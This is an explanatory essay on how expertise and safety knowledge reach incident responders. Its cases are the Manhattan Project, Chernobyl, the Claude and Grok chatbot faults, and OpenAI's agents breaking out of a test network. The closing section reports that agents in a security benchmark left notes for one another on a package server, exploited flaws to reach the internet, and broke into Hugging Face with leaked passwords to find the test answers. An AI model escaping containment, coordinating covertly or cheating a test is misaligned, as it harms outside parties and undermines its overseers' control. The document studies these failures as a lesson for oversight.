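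In the third incident, a security measure slowed down the investigation. The company recorded every command its engineers typed on an important server, partly to satisfy auditors. When the program that processed these records slowed down, each command had to wait until the attempt to record it timed out, so even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers could log in and knew what they were doing, but every step was slow until they found the cause and stopped the faulty program.

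SNAFUcatchers also found that experts need regular contact with a system to be useful quickly. Somebody called in without context has to learn what happened before the problem appeared, what the first responders tried and how the system changed as a result. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, five engineers who had built the faulty component about three years earlier joined the call in the middle of the night. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025), which drew on an insider's account, their help probably shortened the outage. The component's other builders may have been asleep, but five seems to have been enough.

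### How extra people slow a response

Suppose an expert needs five minutes to brief each newcomer, and twelve newcomers join one at a time over an hour. The expert spends the whole hour briefing them and has no time to work on the problem. The newcomers may save time later, but nobody knows at the start whether the incident will last long enough for them to make up that hour. SNAFUcatchers describe this as a dilemma for the people already at work, who can either concentrate on the fault or prepare help they may not need.

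Laura Maguire, who took part in the SNAFUcatchers research at Ohio State, has studied these difficulties in detail. Her article in ACM Queue opens with an outage at a service with more than 77,000 users. Within a minute or so of the first complaint, five responders were reading logs. In under seven minutes they had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. By the tenth minute there were ten responders, and they had asked three other support teams for help. It would have been hard for one person to do this much so quickly.

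But adding each responder takes effort. Somebody has to notice that the team is short of a skill, work out who has it, find out whether they are free, contact them, wait for an answer, prepare a summary and give them access to the right tools. The video call may also fail. These problems are trivial on an ordinary day, but during an outage they take up attention that the responders need for fixing it.

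Dividing up the work creates more coordination. If every responder had to stay in touch with every other, five people would have 10 pairs to maintain, ten would have 45 and twenty would have 190. If everyone reports to a commander instead, a twenty-person team has only 19 links, but they all lead to the same person. Maguire argues that this works for slow or familiar incidents, but that the commander becomes a bottleneck in fast and unusual ones. A commander who follows the technical details falls behind on directing people, and vice versa. In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire goes further and says that incident command can delay a solution.

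Responders often deal with this by moving to a private channel, where a few of them can think without interruption. Managers reviewing the incident tend to see this as a breach of procedure and try to prevent it. Maguire thinks they should allow it and make sure someone reports the results to the main group, because otherwise everyone else works from old information.

Maguire observed real incidents, but this evidence doesn't show how much delay each extra person causes. Serious incidents last longer and also attract more people, so a crowded response might be slow simply because the problem was hard. The finding that newcomers take up experts' attention is more certain, because newcomers need explanations. It implies a limit on how many people should work on an incident at once, but doesn't establish a specific number. The limit depends on the pace of the incident and on how well the team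 members know one another, since experienced colleagues need fewer explanations.

The same limit may apply to AI agents. Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity* (2026) points out that engineers now run several coding agents in parallel, and that coordination takes more work as the number of agents grows, as it does with people. Ten agents investigating a fault could produce ten reports that somebody has to read and reconcile.

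None of this limits how many people may know about a system before anything goes wrong, or follow an incident without taking part. *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response* reports that several hundred people sometimes watch an incident chat channel. Watching lets them see when they will be needed and arrive informed, but their questions can drive the core team into a private channel. NASA's mission control handled this better during shuttle flights. Specialists could listen to one another's audio channels when they weren't directly involved, and someone coming on duty could catch up without taking much time from the people dealing with the emergency.

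## Two nuclear programmes that kept safety knowledge from their operators

NASA's specialists could listen to one another at work, but the US Army restricted the sharing of knowledge when it built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced uranium for it. The Army tried to keep everything the scientists knew within Los Alamos. Forty years later, the designers of the Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, knew about a dangerous flaw that the reactor's operators did not understand.

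### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the workers below them had no idea what they were doing. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at one of the plants, worked with uranium that people called only "Tuballoy", according to the introduction to *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2005). The Army presumably wanted to limit what any one spy or careless employee could give away.

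The plants were built to separate out uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. A neutron that hits a uranium-235 atom can split it, releasing energy and more neutrons. If, on average, at least one of the new neutrons splits another atom, the reaction sustains itself. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this to happen. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps enough of them inside.

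According to Feynman, the Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, so it concluded there was no danger. But that amount was for dry metal. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a chain reaction in a tank of uranium solution needs far less material. Such a reaction would be far weaker than a bomb, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

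Feynman recalled that water cut the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction to about a hundredth. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reports that Los Alamos put the critical mass of bare uranium-235 metal at about 60 kg in March 1943, and that another estimate from that month was 30 kg, give or take 15. Feynman's later safety limit for half-enriched uranium in water was 350 grams. These figures fit his recollection, though they aren't strictly comparable because a safety limit is lower than a critical mass.

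Nobody at Oak Ridge had asked about this. The danger came to light because of a different problem: the plant kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 content wrong, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, over the Army's objections. On the way through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle purified uranium in the same way. They said they would, and Segrè asked if it wouldn't explode. According to Feynman, the Army responded that this proved Los Alamos should never have let any information reach the plant, because now everyone was upset.

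J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with both sets of results and found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so a storekeeper who knew everything about one room could still have set off a chain reaction.

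### What Feynman told the engineers

Before the meeting where Feynman was to report, a lieutenant passed on an order from the colonel in charge that he tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons work. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" without understanding the reasons, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. Oppenheimer had given him the threat about responsibility beforehand, in case the right technical people did not attend. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

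Feynman then explained that too much uranium in one place is dangerous, that slow neutrons are more effective than fast ones, and that the metal cadmium absorbs neutrons. This was elementary at Los Alamos, but nobody at the meeting had heard any of it. Staff set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants.

Feynman told this story for laughs, and it makes him look very good. Wellerstein (2014), in *Feynman and the Bomb*, calls Feynman's wartime stories "half just-for-laughs and half lookit-mee!" and notes that they omit most of the actual work. Galison (1998), in *Feynman's War*, used documents from the Los Alamos archives to confirm that the meeting took place on 25 April 1944 and that Feynman had spent the night before writing the report. Colonel K. D. Nichols, presumably the colonel of the story, was there. Galison's account of the documents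 does not confirm the ultimatum or the five minutes of thought, so we have only Feynman's word for those.

The documents also show that staff received many rules along with the reasons for them. They could store any quantity of natural uranium. At 5% enrichment the limit in water was 30 pounds, and at 50% it was the 350 grams mentioned above, unless the water contained cadmium. They had to design storage so that nobody could stack boxes too closely, and they had to plan for floods, because water could make a safe store dangerous.

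In 1945 Feynman gave the engineers a simple test for a chain reaction, which was that a system is critical if

2.15 × U × F = 1

Here 2.15 is the average number of new neutrons, U is the fraction of them that slow down inside the material, and F is the fraction of slow neutrons that go on to split an atom. If 80% of the neutrons in a tank slow down and half of those split an atom, the product is 0.86 and the reaction dies out. With a second tank beside it, some of the escaping neutrons come back. If that raises F to 0.6, the product is 1.03 and the reaction grows. Cadmium works by lowering F. An engineer could apply this to a storeroom without knowing how a bomb brings its metal together or sets it off.

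Staff who knew the reasons could also handle cases the rules did not cover. In November 1944 Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff used Feynman's preliminary figures for some waste tanks to make a new estimate, and suggested coating the tanks with cadmium. Feynman checked and found that Ruhoff had been too cautious, which was a much better mistake than the one Segrè discovered. The coating was unnecessary because at most 60% of the neutrons leaving a tank would return to it, 20% from the other tanks and 40% from the floor and ceiling, and the design was already safe for 80%.

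Feynman briefed officers, managers and engineers, and there is no sign that the thousands of workers heard the lecture. They may not have needed to, because if the shelves make it impossible to stack boxes too closely, the person stacking them is safe without knowing why. Explaining a hazard to the designers can therefore reduce the number of operators who have to understand it.

By 1946 staff at Oak Ridge's K-25 plant were studying the problem. That August Clifford Beck, a technical consultant there, wrote a report with several colleagues on dangerous accumulations of uranium, according to the official history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb project. The report listed ten kinds of emergency, from power failure to a sustained chain reaction, and the plant had worked out procedures in advance, though it had never had a chain reaction. In December General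 Leslie Groves, the head of the project, let K-25 enrich uranium to more than 93%, on condition that it followed the precautions of a safety committee whose members included the director of Los Alamos and a vice president of the company running the plant. The war was over by then and the bomb was no longer a secret, so these measures can't be credited entirely to Feynman's visit.

Secrecy had also slowed work at Los Alamos itself. The Army had assigned young technicians to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group and got permission to explain the purpose of the work, they finished nine problems in three months. Part of this improvement probably came from the change of supervisor, since the previous one had lost interest in supervising. But the technicians also began inventing better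 methods, including a way to correct an error without restarting the calculation, which would have been hard to do without knowing what the numbers meant.

### How the RBMK's shutdown rods could raise its power

The RBMK's operators knew they were running a nuclear reactor, but they did not know what might happen when they tried to shut it down. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), which reprints two Soviet investigations. It is usually called INSAG-7 after the group that wrote it, the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety.

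In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and water flows through channels to carry away the heat. Because the graphite already slows the neutrons, the water mainly holds the chain reaction back by absorbing some of them. Control rods, which absorb neutrons much more strongly, slide into other water-filled channels. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators pulled a rod up, the graphite kept water from filling the gap, so raising the rod had a bigger effect.

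The core was 7 metres high. When a rod was all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The rod moved at 0.4 metres per second, so it took about three seconds to push out all the water. Meanwhile, the rod's absorbing part entered at the top, but the core was so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors.

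The danger depended on how many rods were already part of the way in, because those began to absorb neutrons in the middle of the core straight away. Soviet engineers measured this with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption available in the core. Calculations after the accident gave these results for an emergency shutdown:

| Margin | Effect in the first seconds |
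|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slows the reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods (the minimum allowed) | Slows it only weakly for six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speeds it up for eight seconds |

A second flaw made the first one worse. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so boiling sped up the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. This effect also grew as the margin fell. A shutdown that began by raising the power could therefore set off a much larger rise.

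### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. According to one of the Soviet investigations in INSAG-7, a commission that the responsible ministry set up afterwards understood that the reactor's design was to blame and recommended work towards a faster emergency shutdown. The ministry did not act on this, and nobody told the people in charge of running other RBMKs the real causes. The accident showed that the reactor could become unstable, though it did not reveal the problem with the rods. The margin at Leningrad had also been well below 15 rods.

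Physicists found the rod flaw by experiment in late 1983 while starting up two new RBMKs, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl Unit 4, which would explode in 1986. This time the chief designer did notify the other plants, and promised changes to the rods and a limit on how many of them operators could pull all the way out, but neither happened. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The proposed limit was also poor, because it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

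Quite a few people knew, including the designers, the scientific institute that supervised them, the teams that started up the two reactors and whoever read the notice at each plant. But their knowledge did not reach the control room in a usable form. Operators had a rule that the margin must stay at 15 or more, but they thought it was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that a low margin could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each figure.

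Early on 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. Reactor power had dropped far below the level planned for the test. To keep the reactor going, they had pulled out nearly all the control rods, and they went ahead with the test even though the reactivity margin was below the limit. A timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International shows an operator pressing the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, power surge alarms went off, and the rods stopped before they were fully in.

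INSAG's first report, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators and did not mention the rod flaw. Western analysts then found that steam alone did not easily explain the surge and proposed the rods as the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. INSAG-7 therefore moved most of the emphasis from the operators to the design. It also withdrew some of the earlier accusations, including the claim that the operators had broken a rule against running at low power, since no such rule existed. It listed operators' "inadequate understanding" of their plant's safety among the causes and found that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had happened in the Leningrad accident or why.

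The report also criticises the operators, calling some of their actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. It concedes that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. One view is that boiling started it as the pumps slowed, and that the rods only made it worse. INSAG considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The case for telling operators holds either way, because everyone agrees that they were relying on a shutdown system that could increase the reactor's power.

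Telling the operators at the last moment would have been useless, because with the reactor in that state, pressing the button and leaving it alone were both dangerous. They needed to know hours earlier, when they could still have abandoned the test.

### Sharing the hazard without the secrets

Chernobyl is the best evidence for Feynman's argument to the colonel. Its operators broke a rule for hours without knowing the reason for it. They might have broken it even if they had known, but a limit that seems to be about spreading power evenly is much easier to disregard than one that keeps the emergency shutdown from raising the power.

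Secrecy at Oak Ridge was a deliberate policy with a sensible purpose. At Chernobyl, INSAG-7 attributes the staff's ignorance of the Leningrad accident to poor communication between organisations, although the official story about a manufacturing defect probably made this worse. The Soviet case is therefore weaker evidence about need-to-know rules, but it does show that people can lack vital safety information even when nobody would lose anything by sharing it. A warning about the rods would have been short, and the operators already worked with the reactor every day.

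The Army had a real secret to protect at Oak Ridge, and it gave the plant the safety knowledge without revealing that secret. Feynman's list of what he explained covers neutrons, water, cadmium and spacing, but not the design of the weapon. The two could not be separated completely. Feynman describes the colonel as deciding whether information about how the bomb works should be in the plant at all, and a clever engineer could have inferred from the lecture that the uranium was for a very powerful explosive. The Army accepted that small leak to keep its workers from being killed.

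Klaus Fuchs, a friend in Feynman's dormitory, lent him a car to visit his dying wife in Albuquerque, and used the same car to carry secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, where Army policy concentrated the secrets, so keeping plant engineers ignorant of cadmium would not have stopped him. This doesn't prove that need-to-know failed, since it may have stopped other spies at Oak Ridge from learning more.

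Information alone does not make a machine safe. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, wrote a bitter reply to INSAG in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that if a reactor can explode under conditions its staff cannot avoid, the only answer is to forbid its operation, and that explaining the danger just means "the operators will know why they died or were maimed". Dyatlov was defending his own conduct, but his point is fair. Oak Ridge's engineers could redesign the plant once they understood the problem, whereas Chernobyl's operators could not redesign the control rods, and the people who could have done so already knew about the danger. Soviet officials announced the main technical fixes within a month and a half of the accident, including raising the minimum margin to 30 rods and keeping nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

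### When nobody fully understands the machine

These cases may offer limited lessons for AI because in both of them somebody knew the answer. Los Alamos could work out a safe amount of uranium in a few days, and Soviet physicists had measured what the rods did. The only problem was getting that knowledge to the people who needed it. When an AI model attacks a real server during a test, there may be no expert like Feynman to call in. Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' attacks, so it had no single explanation to share.

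This objection is right about explanations and about how far a warning can be trusted. Feynman could predict what a flood would do to a storeroom that had never flooded, and could check a plant from its blueprints before it was built. Nobody can do that for a frontier model, because its test results cover only the situations that somebody tried. An AI company therefore can't give its staff anything as reliable as a 350-gram limit, and a card that listed only the known warning signs could make them overconfident.

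But nuclear knowledge was less complete than the objection suggests. Feynman told the engineers that the method traded accuracy for speed and simplicity, and he added safety margins to cover the errors. The RBMK's designers had no calculations of how steam would affect the reaction below half power, and good three-dimensional computer models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. A start-up test revealed the rod flaw, much as a lab learns that its model sometimes looks for a way out of a test network. The physicists did not know all the flaw's possible consequences, and one warning at the time was that more analysis would reveal other dangerous situations. But they knew enough to tell every operator never to pull out nearly all the rods.

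A warning of that kind is also enough for people to contain a misbehaving model. AI companies with need-to-know rules, such as OpenAI, could share it without revealing how they trained the model.

When no expert has all the answers, it is also more important for people with different knowledge to see one another's work. The workers moving the green water at Oak Ridge didn't know it was dangerous, and the Los Alamos physicists who understood the danger didn't know it was being wheeled around in a tank until Segrè went to look.

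## Two chatbot faults of 2025: who could see the evidence at Anthropic and xAI

Emilio Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge by inspecting the plant in person. When Anthropic's chatbot Claude began giving worse answers in August 2025, the engineers who understood its servers could not examine the evidence as freely, because the company limits staff access to users' conversations. The same year, anyone could read what xAI's chatbot Grok was posting on the social network X, but somebody had changed Grok's instructions without the review that would have told colleagues about the change.

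### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic explained the decline in an engineering post on 17 September 2025. It blamed three bugs in the software and servers that deliver Claude to users, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The earliest bug began on 5 August. The software that distributes requests among servers sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected a small percentage of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, according to the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The share grew from 29 August and peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August.

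The other two bugs affected how Claude chose its words. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one of the most likely. On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, introduced errors into this process. Around the same time, a hidden bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, began to affect how the program found the most likely tokens. If a model rates "Paris" as by far the best way to finish a sentence about the capital of France, but the program leaves "Paris" off its list of candidates, the user gets a worse word.

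The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes what users saw:

| Bug | Effect on answers | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Generally weaker | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Odd characters, broken code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Poorer choices more often than normal | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks from late August |

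Anthropic opened an incident in early September and announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes. The announcement came 38 days after the first bug began and about two and a half weeks after the others.

Much of the difficulty came from the bugs overlapping. On 31 August, someone using Sonnet 4 could run into either of two bugs, and someone using Haiku 3.5 could run into a third. Someone using Opus 4.1 was unaffected that day but might have received corrupted answers three days earlier. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms and their frequency varied between them. When bugs overlap like this, correctly fixing one leaves the others in place, so people keep complaining and the engineer may conclude that the repair missed the cause.

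A quick check could easily miss the routing bug too. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests were unaffected, so an engineer who sent four test requests had at least an even chance of seeing nothing unusual (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). On 9 September, Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, but a live test of that model was useless by then because the wrong setting had stopped affecting it on 28 August.

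### Engineers who could not see the conversations

Old conversations would have been the best evidence, but Anthropic wrote in its post that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the ones they needed to reproduce the problem. To reproduce a bug, an engineer needs the exact request, the bad answer and a record of which server produced it, so that they can send the request again and compare the results. Without such an example, even someone who knows the servers perfectly has to guess which of millions of answers went wrong.

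These controls protect users' privacy, unlike OpenAI's need-to-know rules, which protect the company's own secrets from theft. People tell Claude about their illnesses and paste in their employers' code, and most of them don't expect an engineer to read it. Giving every engineer access to every conversation would have been a bad way to fix a bug that mostly made answers somewhat worse.

However, users can choose to share their own conversations, and that is largely how Anthropic solved the problem. The Decoder reports that internal checks did not catch the bugs right away and that the team identified them only after numerous user reports. Users who knew nothing about Anthropic's servers supplied evidence that its experts lacked, and the company thanked the community for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate these bugs".

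Anthropic also has a tool, Anthropic Insights, that groups and counts conversations without showing anyone the text. Anthropic has used it to give data to outside researchers. Such a tool might show that complaints about stray characters had jumped on 25 August, so engineers would know where to look. But it could not give them a request to rerun. To get one, a company could let a few responders open the relevant conversations during an incident and log what they read. This would expose far less than giving all engineers access, and would help more than adding engineers without access.

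Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy. Mike Hearn, commenting on the programmers' forum Hacker News, thought the company was relying too much on evaluations and seemed to lack unit tests, which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. His complaint is reasonable, because an evaluation may show that answers have got worse without showing which part is broken. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Each kind needs people who understand it, so using fewer would also reduce the number of experts Anthropic must be able to reach in an incident.

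### Another three faults in 2026

The changes did not prevent a similar episode the following spring. Users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). In April 2026 the company again found three overlapping causes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

One was a deliberate choice. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Anthropic told users about the change and reversed it on 7 April after they said they preferred better answers.

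Another was a bug introduced on 26 March, when Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once. The program instead deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Staff struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because of an experiment that ran only inside the company. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took them more than a week, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

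The bug came from the interaction of three parts of the system. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty change, with all the code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Here too, the reviewer needed both enough skill and access to the other parts.

The last cause was a new line in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Staff tested this for several weeks and saw no harm. After the release on 16 April, they removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew the line on 20 April.

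It is hard to say how well the 2025 reforms worked. As in 2025, Anthropic's evaluations at first failed to reproduce the 2026 faults, and the company said that users' feedback had made the diagnosis possible. But the 2026 faults were in the product built around the model, and Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected. That might reflect better monitoring since 2025, though Anthropic does not explain how it checked.

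The long search also damaged trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic had been investigating since early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Staff who cannot reproduce a fault may be tempted to doubt the people reporting it.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, make those changes easier to review and audit, and release risky changes gradually.

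### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model, and one new sentence may affect every answer. xAI had trouble with such changes several times in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. xAI's Igor Babuschkin, apparently referring to that incident, wrote in a post he later deleted that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

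The next change, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about white South Africans, in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when someone asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed farm murders and an anti-apartheid song. xAI gave no end time, but Platformer reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that somebody deleted many of the answers.

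Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the May change got around xAI's review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not explain how a person without authorisation had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. It is also unclear how many employees could have done the same, but the February and May incidents show that xAI's review process did not stop a determined or careless employee from changing what Grok told the public.

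xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when xAI temporarily disabled Grok's replies on X.

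Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and, xAI says, began investigating immediately. Even if they noticed just before noon, Grok kept replying for about three more hours. xAI explained what caused the posts but not why it took so long to stop the replies. Someone on call with clear authority could have turned the replies off after the first few posts and left the investigation for later.

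It is also unclear whether the new checks failed. xAI did not say who made the July update or whether anyone reviewed it, so the change may have been authorised. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what checks the company had introduced after May and whether it followed a different process in July. A second reviewer might not have helped if nobody realised the update would bring back the old instructions.

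xAI wrote that its investigation "later determined" that the update was to blame, which suggests that the responders did not make the connection straight away. A list of recent changes, with times, would have made an update from the previous night an obvious suspect. Such a list would have been less useful for Claude's routing bug, because the share of bad answers rose sharply more than three weeks after the bug first appeared.

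### What the published prompts revealed

xAI's staff found the cause in July by changing parts of the instructions and seeing what happened to Grok's answers. They blamed three passages. One told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "politically correct" people, another to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The result, xAI said, was that Grok went along with extremist views already in a thread instead of rejecting them.

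Outsiders tried to diagnose the fault from the prompts published on GitHub. On 10 July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison guessed that two lines in Grok's published prompts were the cause (Willison, 2026). One was an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and the other was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the published prompts.

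In this case, publishing the prompts led a careful outsider to the wrong lines, but it also let Willison check xAI's explanation against the public record and find that the record was incomplete. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Even a complete record might have explained only part of what happened. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the deeper fault was in how xAI had trained Grok or in its other safeguards, and outsiders could not have seen either by reading the prompts.

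The published prompts were more helpful a few days later, with the newly released Grok 4. Outsiders noticed that it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's views before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what the company or its owner, Musk, might have said. Grok 4 had also searched the web for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. This time xAI posted the corrected instructions on GitHub, where Willison could read exactly what had changed. Publication helped outsiders understand the fix, although they had discovered the Musk searches by using Grok.

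In November 2025, Anthropic and xAI were the only two of the eight companies compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. These prompts would not have helped with the faulty line in April 2026, which was in Claude Code. By then, according to Willison (2026), Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. In spring 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's repository, showed that the repository had not been updated for six months.

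In July 2026 xAI published the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the system prompt, after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of private files. The release contained only one saved version, so outsiders could not see how the code had changed. To investigate a sudden fault, they would also need the earlier versions and their dates.

### Access to data and control over changes

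Grok's faults lasted hours and Claude's lasted weeks, but this doesn't show that xAI handled incidents better. Grok's praise for Hitler was unmistakable, whereas slightly worse code from Claude could be put down to a hard problem or bad luck. Grok was also posting in public, while Anthropic had to wait for users to send it examples. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists public comments on X as one of the ways xAI might learn of an incident. It also acknowledges that most people use AI in private, which makes reports from outsiders less useful than they are on social media.

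At Anthropic, then, too few people had both the relevant expertise and permission to see the evidence. xAI's staff could read Grok's posts like anyone else, but a change could reach the public without colleagues knowing. To prevent that, at least two people have to know about every change before it goes live. xAI already had a review process in May, but someone got around it, so the software also has to block changes that only one person has approved.

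xAI's framework counts system prompts among its safeguards because they tell its models to refuse seriously harmful requests and not to deceive users. Anyone who can edit those prompts alone can therefore remove a safeguard, so this access is a safety risk as well as a potential embarrassment.

A second approval offers little protection against an honest mistake, since Anthropic's bug passed several reviews. It can also slow down an urgent repair. A sensible rule would require two people to approve new instructions but let any one responder restore the last approved version or turn off the chatbot's replies. Companies would have to put that authority in writing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of five leading developers, including Anthropic and xAI, sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

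## What different groups inside OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

Unclear authority was also a problem at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the intrusion, but the tests that led to it continued, apart from a short break in early July.

The main source is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, OpenAI describes its own mistakes, and it had reason to choose its words carefully because Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The company does not name the staff who saw the warning signs or say how many of them there were.

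The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests without the safeguards in its public products to measure the most a model can do, and relies on an isolated network to protect everyone else. The agents turned a shared server for software packages into a message board and used flaws in the server to reach the internet. They got into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, with the help of passwords that people had left exposed online.

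Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, had a minor role. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never intended to release it. Only a small number of staff used it, so few people can have been familiar with how it tended to behave.

### Late May: an internal team sees the agents talking

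The trouble began during training, before ExploitGym. On 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to get onto the internet, which they were not supposed to be able to reach.

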